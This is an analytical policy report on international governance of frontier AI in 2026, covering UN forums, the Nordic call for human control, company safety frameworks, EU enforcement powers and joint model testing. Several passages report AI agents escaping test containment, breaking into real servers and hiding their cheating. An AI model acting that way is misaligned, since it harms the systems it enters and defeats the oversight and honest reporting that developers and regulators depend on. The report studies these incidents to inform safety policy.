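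The Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, drew 170 countries, along with companies and civil society groups, and ended with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, led its work on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay and her co-author (2026) write that the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them still have no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel from the Panel into the Dialogue before its next session. They also propose a common safety baseline drawn from existing texts, a trust fund so that poorer countries can attend, and small cross-border trials of different regulatory systems. They call these "no regret" steps that the UN could take immediately. The steps would cost little, but they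 would improve the discussion more than they would constrain any developer.

### The September 2026 turn

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests, and by September frontier risk was again at the top of the diplomatic agenda. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

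On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal to keep frontier models under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

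1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

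The call stayed open for more signatures, and 21 countries had signed by the next day. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them. Only five of the Network's ten members, counting the EU as one, had signed at the launch. Most of the governments with the best access to frontier models were therefore absent.

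Norwegian critics quickly made the same complaint. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes the law professor Malcolm Langford, who said that the call was not a treaty and contained no obligations or sanctions, only a promise to want to make rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, added that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. Both are right about the text's legal force. But the signatories could make testing mandatory in their own markets without waiting for the United States, and few developers would give up the combined EU and Canadian market. Whether the signatories do so is a better test of the call than how many signed it. The Future of Life Institute's response to the UN week, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), welcomed the appeals but asked for practical solutions.

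Two days after the launch, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI and international security. The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, when speakers debated both risks and rewards, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The Council held another debate, lasting three hours, in September 2025, which the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) transcribes. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all members at the time, followed with a joint statement that December, the Stimson Center reports. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

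Bengio told ambassadors that agents from leading companies had escaped containment and hidden their cheating, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He called for the licensing of frontier AI. Three company heads also spoke: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the four proposed:

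| Speaker | Rules and standards | Findings | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to share new vulnerabilities and threats | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents |
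| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests for misuse and loss of control | Evaluation and verification systems through which states can assess models and check commitments | Notification of incidents that matter for global security |
| Delangue | Wider use of open-source AI, to spread control among more companies and countries | Mandatory sharing of the full record of what an agent did | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure |

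All four wanted better reporting of incidents, but they disagreed more about openness. Altman wanted secure channels for sensitive findings, whereas Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, thought secrecy mainly puts defenders at a disadvantage. Each position suits the speaker's business, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and Hugging Face hosts open ones. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

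Governments disagreed more than the briefers did. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and wanted international regulation. Kratsios replied that worries about control did not justify pausing development or creating new global structures. He said governments should build their own expertise and institutions and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* describes a similar message to the Council a year earlier, so the incidents of 2026 had not changed the American position on global governance.

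China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and warned against technology "cliques" that force other countries to take sides. Russia's deputy representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue between governments to be based on consensus, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

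The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member. In 2004 it required all states to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state groups. A ban on using AI to make such weapons could follow that model. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, and members did not negotiate one at the September meeting, which was a briefing. Three days later the United States and China announced their own incident channel outside the UN.

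### Broad membership or small groups

The first argument for a broad forum is that every country exposed to the risk has a fair claim to a say in the rules. An agent can break into a hospital in a country that has no seat at the G7 and no institute in the Network. Broad membership also extends the reach of the rules. If only a few countries require tests, a developer could move or sell elsewhere, and an open-weight model can run anywhere. Rules from a small group are also easier to dismiss as an attempt to keep others behind, which is the point of Fu's remark about cliques.

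Large forums are slow, and when they decide by consensus, the least willing government has a veto. It is also unsafe to share sensitive findings, such as an unrepaired flaw in a water system, with 170 delegations. A small group can agree on who receives such a finding and exclude a member who leaks it. It can also focus on the few countries that have frontier developers.

Selective American support also weakens the UN as a venue. In *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing*, Patrick and Zaritsky (2026) argue that Washington is fragmenting the organisation by supporting some of its functions while letting others wither. They are writing about the UN as a whole, but the American vote against the AI Panel fits the pattern. Without help from the country with the most frontier developers, a UN body with a universal mandate would have legitimacy but little information.

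The G7 has the opposite problem, because it includes the United States and several close partners but not China. Its members still disagree. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic's newest models offline to comply with export controls, days before Amodei urged American leadership at the G7. Capacity reports that French president Emmanuel Macron was glad US officials had recognised the danger but called the reaction "strictly nationalist". The G20, where Britain wants its global agreement, includes the United States, China, India and the EU and is still small enough for negotiation. It also works by consensus, so Kratsios's objection would apply there too.

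Mid-sized countries could instead form their own group. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) argues that these "bridge powers" now have to choose between depending on foreign AI and limiting its use, which could leave them far behind. They could avoid both by pooling computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. This would give them first-hand evidence about frontier risks and more weight in negotiations. It would also add another team to the race, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually make disaster more likely.

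Small groups sometimes write rules that most of the world later adopts. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of countries on its warning lists. But the task force succeeded because the countries that dominate world finance applied pressure, and the country that leads in frontier AI by a wide margin does not want global rules. For now, small groups seem better suited to handling incident warnings and test results, with the UN sharing what can safely be made public and giving other countries a place to object.

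### The case for a new institution

The third request in the September call revived a question that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) had examined three years earlier. The paper identified work that needs doing internationally, then outlined four bodies that could do it. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI, or buy access to it, for countries that would otherwise go without. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access for large-scale safety research.

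Ho and colleagues kept the four bodies separate because their jobs can conflict. An organisation that spreads powerful AI to poorer countries also spreads technology that people can misuse, so one body might struggle to both promote and restrict it. They also saw problems with each proposal. A scientific commission could become politicised while the evidence is still thin. A standard-setter may fall behind the technology and would have to persuade the leading countries to join. A safety project could draw researchers away from the companies that have the most advanced models, and those companies may refuse to share them for security reasons.

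Bengio's report and the UN Panel already do much of the commission's work, and Bengio co-wrote the 2023 paper. The Network does a little of the safety project's work. The largest gap is the governance organisation, which is roughly what the September call describes. Supporters of the call argue that no government can check from outside whether a foreign developer keeps its promises, and that rivals will not slow down without such a check. Some people in the industry agree. In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a letter asking for tools, built with international coordination, that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules (Fortune, 2026). According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog.

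Many supporters of an international AI agency take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as their model. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, writes that some see such comparisons as an aid to understanding strategic competition, while others see them as a distraction from what is new about AI. McNamara also notes that several nuclear arms control treaties have collapsed in recent years. AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Large data centres are easier to find, so an agency could more plausibly monitor big training runs than the later use of a model.

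A standing agency also takes years to set up, while frontier models change within months. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force only in 1970. An institution with narrow tasks, such as keeping common definitions of incidents and convening states after a serious one, could start sooner and would need fewer powers. It would not satisfy those who want a verified slowdown, but it might survive American opposition to anything that resembles global governance.

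### Whether progress needs a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) explains the slow record by arguing that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The Chernobyl accident is a good precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents.

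The events of 2026 only partly support the argument. The agent incidents led to more diplomatic activity in September than the previous two summits had, including a US–China agreement, but no government moved towards accepting binding limits. A defender of the argument could reply that the incidents did too little damage to count as a crisis. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Neither the September call nor the US–China channel is such an agreement.

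A worse crisis might not help either. Under pressure, governments often protect their own citizens first, as they did with vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and the United States stayed out. Macron's complaint about export controls suggests that governments could respond the same way in an AI emergency. Some harms from frontier AI might also be irreversible, in which case lessons learned afterwards would come too late.

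Experts can start drafting international agreements before a crisis, even if the political will to adopt them depends on one. Governments agreed on the Chernobyl convention within months, partly because IAEA experts had written guidelines on reporting cross-border radioactive releases in 1985, when few governments were interested. Shared definitions of an incident, contact lists and tested ways to pass on evidence could similarly speed up an agreement on AI, and none of them requires a government to accept a global regulator.

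## Making national safety rules and company frameworks compatible

Governments have not yet agreed on the common capability thresholds that ministers sought at the 2024 Seoul summit. Each developer sets its own thresholds, and a few governments have started to regulate how developers write and follow their safety frameworks.

### Inside a safety framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework, and its July version was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its website on 2 December. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. Both documents have the same six basic parts.

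Developers first identify the risks their frameworks will cover, and OpenAI and Anthropic differ on which to include. OpenAI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, but it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. For each risk, a developer works out a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how.

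A capability threshold restates the threat model as something an AI system can do, and evaluations test whether a particular model can do it. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would cause concern. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high one does not prove that the model has it, so the company also consults experts and has specialists try to draw out harmful behaviour. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users with better tools may get more out of it.

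A model that crosses a threshold usually needs stronger safeguards, but its developer may still release it. To reduce the risk of its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security measures that make the models' files harder to steal. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *Path to Astra* calls Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold and sets out stronger safeguards for its release.

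At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to proceed. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards is above the level it accepts. When the evidence is unclear, it may assume that a model has reached a higher capability level. For example, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

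A developer can also stop for reasons outside its thresholds. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company had reworded its policy in April to make clear that it could pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

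The last part is reporting, where Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses unreleased models, lists limitations of the company's analysis and includes a review of that analysis by its model Claude. The policy requires outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

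### One danger, two thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons and a higher one for new weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and also deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | The model gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats (Tier 2) |
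| New weapons | The model replaces scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention (Tier 3) |

A model that helped novices make and use a weapon capable of killing thousands would cross the lower threshold at both companies. A model that helped a science graduate produce a small amount of a known toxic agent, but not spread it, would be harder to classify. OpenAI could place this model in Tier 2, which is about creating the threat. Anthropic's threshold also requires help with deployment and the potential for catastrophe, so the same test result might not meet it.

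Suppose another model runs an automated laboratory and produces a known, regulated pathogen with nobody involved. OpenAI would put the model in Tier 3. Anthropic reserves its upper threshold for new weapons, so the model could reach only the lower one.

The companies also measure "help" from different starting points. For Tier 2, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic gives no year for its lower threshold, and for its upper one it uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A 2026 model that only repeats what a 2023 chatbot could explain adds something over the 2021 baseline but nothing over the 2023 one.

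Neither company says how many novices must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised an earlier OpenAI threshold for not making clear whether a model had to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The words "meaningful" in Tier 2 and "significantly" in Anthropic's text leave the same question open.

Anthropic and OpenAI could also agree that a model has crossed a danger threshold but protect it differently. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises to keep certain protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. For models that could help create new weapons, it recommends that the whole industry protect model files well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but it does not commit to doing this alone. OpenAI's document does not tie a fixed set of safeguards to each biological tier.

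### Six sets of rules

Governments have mostly let developers set the thresholds and instead regulated matters such as whether a developer has a framework, what topics it covers and whether the developer follows it.

| Regime | Legal force | What it requires of a framework | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Voluntary promise by companies | Thresholds for intolerable risk and a plan to stay below them; no development or deployment if safeguards cannot do so | No regulator; companies report publicly |
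| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice (Code from 2025) | Act binding, Code optional | The Act requires evaluations, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. The Code adds a written framework with measurable risk tiers, safety margins and a report on each model | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Binding | Large developers must publish and follow a framework on thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and risks from internal use | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
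| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, later amended; due to apply from January 2027) | Binding once it applies | Much the same as California after the amendments | A new state office and the attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Voluntary questionnaire | A description of how the company identifies and manages risks; no required thresholds | The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them |
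| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Matches risks, including weapons misuse and loss of control, with countermeasures, and recommends grading risks; no company framework required | No regulator enforces this text; the CAC enforces separate binding rules |

The two American laws and the EU Act cover overlapping but different sets of models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, its term for the most serious large-scale risks, if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and its framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside California's law. China's guidance grades risk partly by how people use a system and how widely they use it, so the same model could be graded differently in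 two settings.

OpenAI's document combines parts of two of these regimes, the EU Code and the Californian law. Its four risk categories are the ones in the EU Code. Its definition of loss of control follows the Californian law in including conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It also uses California's figure of $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. However, California counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic, and OpenAI's definition mentions only deaths. The definition is open-ended, so OpenAI may well count injuries too, but the document does not say so.

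None of these regimes does much about military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that laws often exempt defence and national security, as the EU's does. It left those areas out of its count because governments often do not publish such rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Making civilian rules compatible would therefore have little bearing on how armed forces handle the same capabilities.

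### What the EU can now enforce

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that the powers apply to any company offering such models in the EU, wherever it is based.

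The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission first specifies what access it needs and by when. This can include source code, the model's weights (the trained parameters that determine how it behaves), and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can tell the developer to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. It may appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

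In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and an initial examination suggests a breach of the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the EU's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to assess compliance through technical talks first, and may use its formal powers when those are not enough.

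The agent break-ins of 2026 may be the first serious test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that leaves a closed test and enters another company's servers does not clearly fall into either category. If the Commission loses the argument, the world's strongest enforcement powers will not cover the tests developers run on unreleased models, which are an important source of risk.

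### Four degrees of alignment

Governments can bring their rules closer to each other in four ways, and each makes different demands on them.

A shared vocabulary is the easiest step because nobody has to change a law. Governments would agree on the meaning of terms such as "novice" and "severe harm", and on a baseline year for measuring how much help a model gives. Each would then publish a table matching its own categories to the common ones. Labels differ even within OpenAI, whose risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses "High" and "Critical" while its legal document uses numbered tiers. With a common vocabulary, an official in Tokyo could tell whether a "Tier 2" model in California had also crossed Anthropic's lower threshold.

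Under a common minimum, every participating government requires at least the same basic precautions and can require more. To set one, a government has to pass a law or get firm commitments from its developers, and it needs staff who can check compliance. The Seoul commitments were a voluntary attempt at a common minimum. California and New York are close to having a binding one, although it only covers what a framework must contain and lets developers decide where to set each threshold.

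Mutual recognition lets two countries keep different rules. Each accepts the other's tests or approvals instead of repeating them, so each government has to trust a foreign regulator and answer to its own citizens if that regulator makes a mistake. The European Union and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. Between 2017 and 2019 the American regulator assessed the inspectorates of the EU's member states and approved them in stages. The arrangement covers only inspections, so each side still decides which medicines to approve.

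A similar deal for frontier AI could let the EU AI Office accept an evaluation of a model's biological risks by the American centre, CAISI, and still decide whether the model may go on sale in Europe. The EU would need to know that the centre had tested the same version of the model, with enough access and time to find problems. The centre tests under voluntary agreements with developers, which might not satisfy a regulator that can demand a model's weights by law.

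Identical rules demand the most from governments, which must adopt the same text, give up the right to amend it alone and usually need a common body to interpret it. The AI Act works this way within the EU, where one text applies in 27 countries and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what it means. No such court exists worldwide, so two regulators could read the same phrase differently. A government can also move towards one of these arrangements without the others. For example, countries may trust each other's inspectors even if their laws differ.

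### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a global version of this trust in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforces them. The organization would certify countries, not inspect companies or AI projects.

To enforce certification, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised AI hardware. The organisation could require countries to impose both bans to get and keep their own certificates. The proposal is inspired by international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

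Aviation shows how one country can push another to improve its safety supervision. The United States rates other countries' aviation authorities on whether they supervise their airlines to international standards. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until it restored the rating in 2023. The airlines lost business because of their government's failings, which gave them a reason to press for better supervision.

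For frontier AI, certifying countries would also let national regulators keep the most sensitive material, such as model weights and the details of a biological test, while the international organisation examined how those regulators work. The organisation would not need a large staff of frontier AI specialists, and companies would have to hand over fewer secrets.

The trade bans would be much harder to apply than an aviation rating. Officials can identify an aircraft by its registration number, but they can't tell from inspecting a car part whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Customs officers would depend on declarations from manufacturers, who may not know what software their suppliers used. A ban on buying AI services directly would be easier to enforce, but it would miss much of the trade that makes the threat effective.

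Excluding the largest AI powers would also harm the countries that exclude them. If the United States refused to take part, a country that banned American AI would lose access to many of the best models before it hurt American developers. The plan therefore needs either American participation or a very large group of buyers acting together. The organisation would also have to decide how to certify a federal country such as the United States, where the binding laws on safety frameworks come from individual states.

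A certificate can also mislead. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn of two common failures. A certified organisation may display the label without changing what it does, or it may follow the rules without achieving their purpose. Similarly, a country could pass a strong law but give its regulator too few staff to enforce it, or its regulator could carefully enforce tests that fail to detect dangerous models. An international organisation would need to look at actual inspections to catch the first problem, and it could catch the second only if the science of evaluation were good enough.

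### Would closer alignment help?

Supporters of aligning national rules worry that developers will release models where the rules are loosest. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause while others go on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It urges countries to harmonise their rules, including the evidence they require, to avoid a "race to the bottom". But a common rule closes gaps only between the countries that adopt it. If the strictest governments agree with each other and the loosest stays out, developers have just as much reason to release their models there.

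Aligning the rules could also save money. OpenAI can already meet the basic requirements of two legal regimes with one document, but each new set of differing rules means more lawyers and reports. The savings would probably be modest for a frontier developer, because paperwork is not its main safety cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% in computing overhead, which identical forms would not reduce. National AI institutes might gain more, since they have fewer staff and could stop repeating each other's work.

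The best argument for aligning frameworks is that it would make evidence comparable. If Anthropic and OpenAI described the same novice, weapon and baseline, a regulator could tell from their test reports which model gave more help. Shared definitions would not be enough, because OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and another company could judge the same scores differently. National institutes are therefore also working on common testing methods, but they cannot compare thresholds while the definitions differ.

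Opponents reply that the methods are too new to standardise, and the companies' record supports them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In February it replaced a system built around fixed safety levels with one based on arguments and evidence, and in May it rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A treaty that had fixed the 2023 thresholds would already be out of date. Anthropic acknowledges in the current version that it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines, which the company expected to change, for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk).

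Lawmakers can avoid much of this by fixing the procedure and leaving the technical details open. Cihon and colleagues recommend that certification focus on governance requirements of lasting value and adjust the technical ones as AI changes. California's law similarly requires large developers to set and publish thresholds but doesn't choose the thresholds for them. But flexible rules leave Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions as far apart as before. Governments could put common definitions in an annex that expires after a year or two unless they renew it, so that outdated tests don't stay in force by default.

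Governments may also settle on whatever the least ambitious one accepts. A common minimum need not have this effect if every country can go further, as the EU does. Mutual recognition is riskier because a strict country that has to accept a lax country's approvals cannot keep the lax country's models out, and its own developers will ask why they face higher costs. The medicine agreement limits this danger by covering inspections and leaving approvals to each side. An AI agreement could similarly recognise only test results and let each country repeat a test if something looks wrong.

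Large developers will also try to shape any common rules, and they have the staff to attend every meeting. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability. Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry guide its policy advocacy. A rule modelled on one company's practices would suit that company and might burden a rival with a different but equally safe approach. But regulators need these companies' knowledge, and a rule is not bad just because a company likes it. OpenAI's proposal also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, which would subject the company's own products to more scrutiny. Regulators can limit the companies' influence by publishing drafts, funding independent experts and checking those experts' financial ties, as the EU does for its outside evaluators. California's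 revenue test spares small developers the cost of a full framework, but it also exempts them from the main duty.

Finally, separate rules let governments experiment. California relies largely on publication and the EU on inspection, and nobody yet knows which prevents more harm. Identical rules would end the comparison before anyone found out. But governments will learn little from it if they record their results in different terms, and shared definitions would make it more useful. This is a good reason to begin with definitions and minimum procedures, and to leave mutual recognition until institutes can show that their tests agree.

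### The American objection to global rules

The US government objects more to an international system dictating how it manages AI's dangers than to managing them. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump described AI as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The article adds that he has warned such rules could hold the US back in its race with China.

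Accounts of the speech differ on what kind of regulation Trump warned against. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) says he warned against "robust" regulation, which could include strict laws at home. The narrower reading fits better with his address to the UN General Assembly two months earlier. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that in that address he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and refused to stifle something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, but promised that the United States would watch it closely through the Department of Justice. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them.

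The administration's safety work is consistent with this position, since CAISSI's tests and the October guidance on AI agent incidents are both voluntary. American officials can revise such guidance quickly and are accountable to American voters for the results. A supporter could add that a treaty written before the summer of 2026 might have included nothing useful about escaped agents, whereas US agencies published advice within months.

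The weakness of this approach is that other governments have to take much of it on trust. A voluntary test protects people abroad only if the developer agrees to it and acts on the result, and those people have no vote in the country where the developer makes these decisions. The United States also uses binding rules across borders when it wants to preserve its lead. Business Standard notes that Trump's November speech came days after his government moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Such controls restrict a company in a third country much as an international body's rules would, although the administration can answer that they are national controls on American technology.

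The Trump administration wants uniform AI rules within the United States. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of state rules burdens developers. Supporters of international alignment make the same complaint about differing national rules, but the administration thinks Washington should write the common rules.

China wants more common rules than the United States does, at least in public. In July, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and at his November meeting with Trump in Shenzhen he asked the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese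 foreign ministry's account of the meeting, but that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

A shared vocabulary would be compatible with the American position, since it creates no regulator and changes no law. Mutual recognition of test results might appeal to Washington too, because a European regulator that accepted CAISI's results would have less reason to demand a model's weights and run its own tests. The EU would probably ask for something in return, such as a guarantee that developers cannot refuse the American tests. The administration would then have to choose between keeping its testing voluntary and sparing its companies the European tests.

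## Joint model testing by national AI institutes

One country can rely on another's tests of an AI model only if both would get much the same result. But in their first joint exercise, three well-staffed national institutes gave the same model the same school maths questions and got scores up to 6.5 percentage points apart. Much of their joint work since then has been about why their results differ.

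### Why two competent teams get different results

A test score depends on both the model and how testers run and grade the test. Many models do better if the prompt includes worked examples or asks them to reason step by step. An agent that can run code can check its own work. Testers also decide how many attempts the model gets and how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may use before the test stops. The language of the prompt can matter too, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Telugu. A grading program may miss a correct answer in an unexpected format, and testers often use a second model as the judge when a question has no single right answer.

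Suppose two institutes test one model on 40 hacking tasks. The model always solves 10 of them, solves each of another 10 on one attempt in five, and never solves the other 20. The first institute allows one attempt per task, so it can expect 10 + 2 = 12 solutions, or 30%. The second allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. For each of the 10 tasks that the model sometimes solves, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the expected score is about 19 tasks, or 47%.

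In this example, each institute also makes a small mistake. The first institute's token limit cuts the model off on four tasks it would otherwise always solve, and the model's score there falls to 20%. The second institute's grader wrongly accepts answers to two of the impossible tasks, and the model's score there rises to 52%. If the two governments had agreed to act at a score of 40%, only the second would act.

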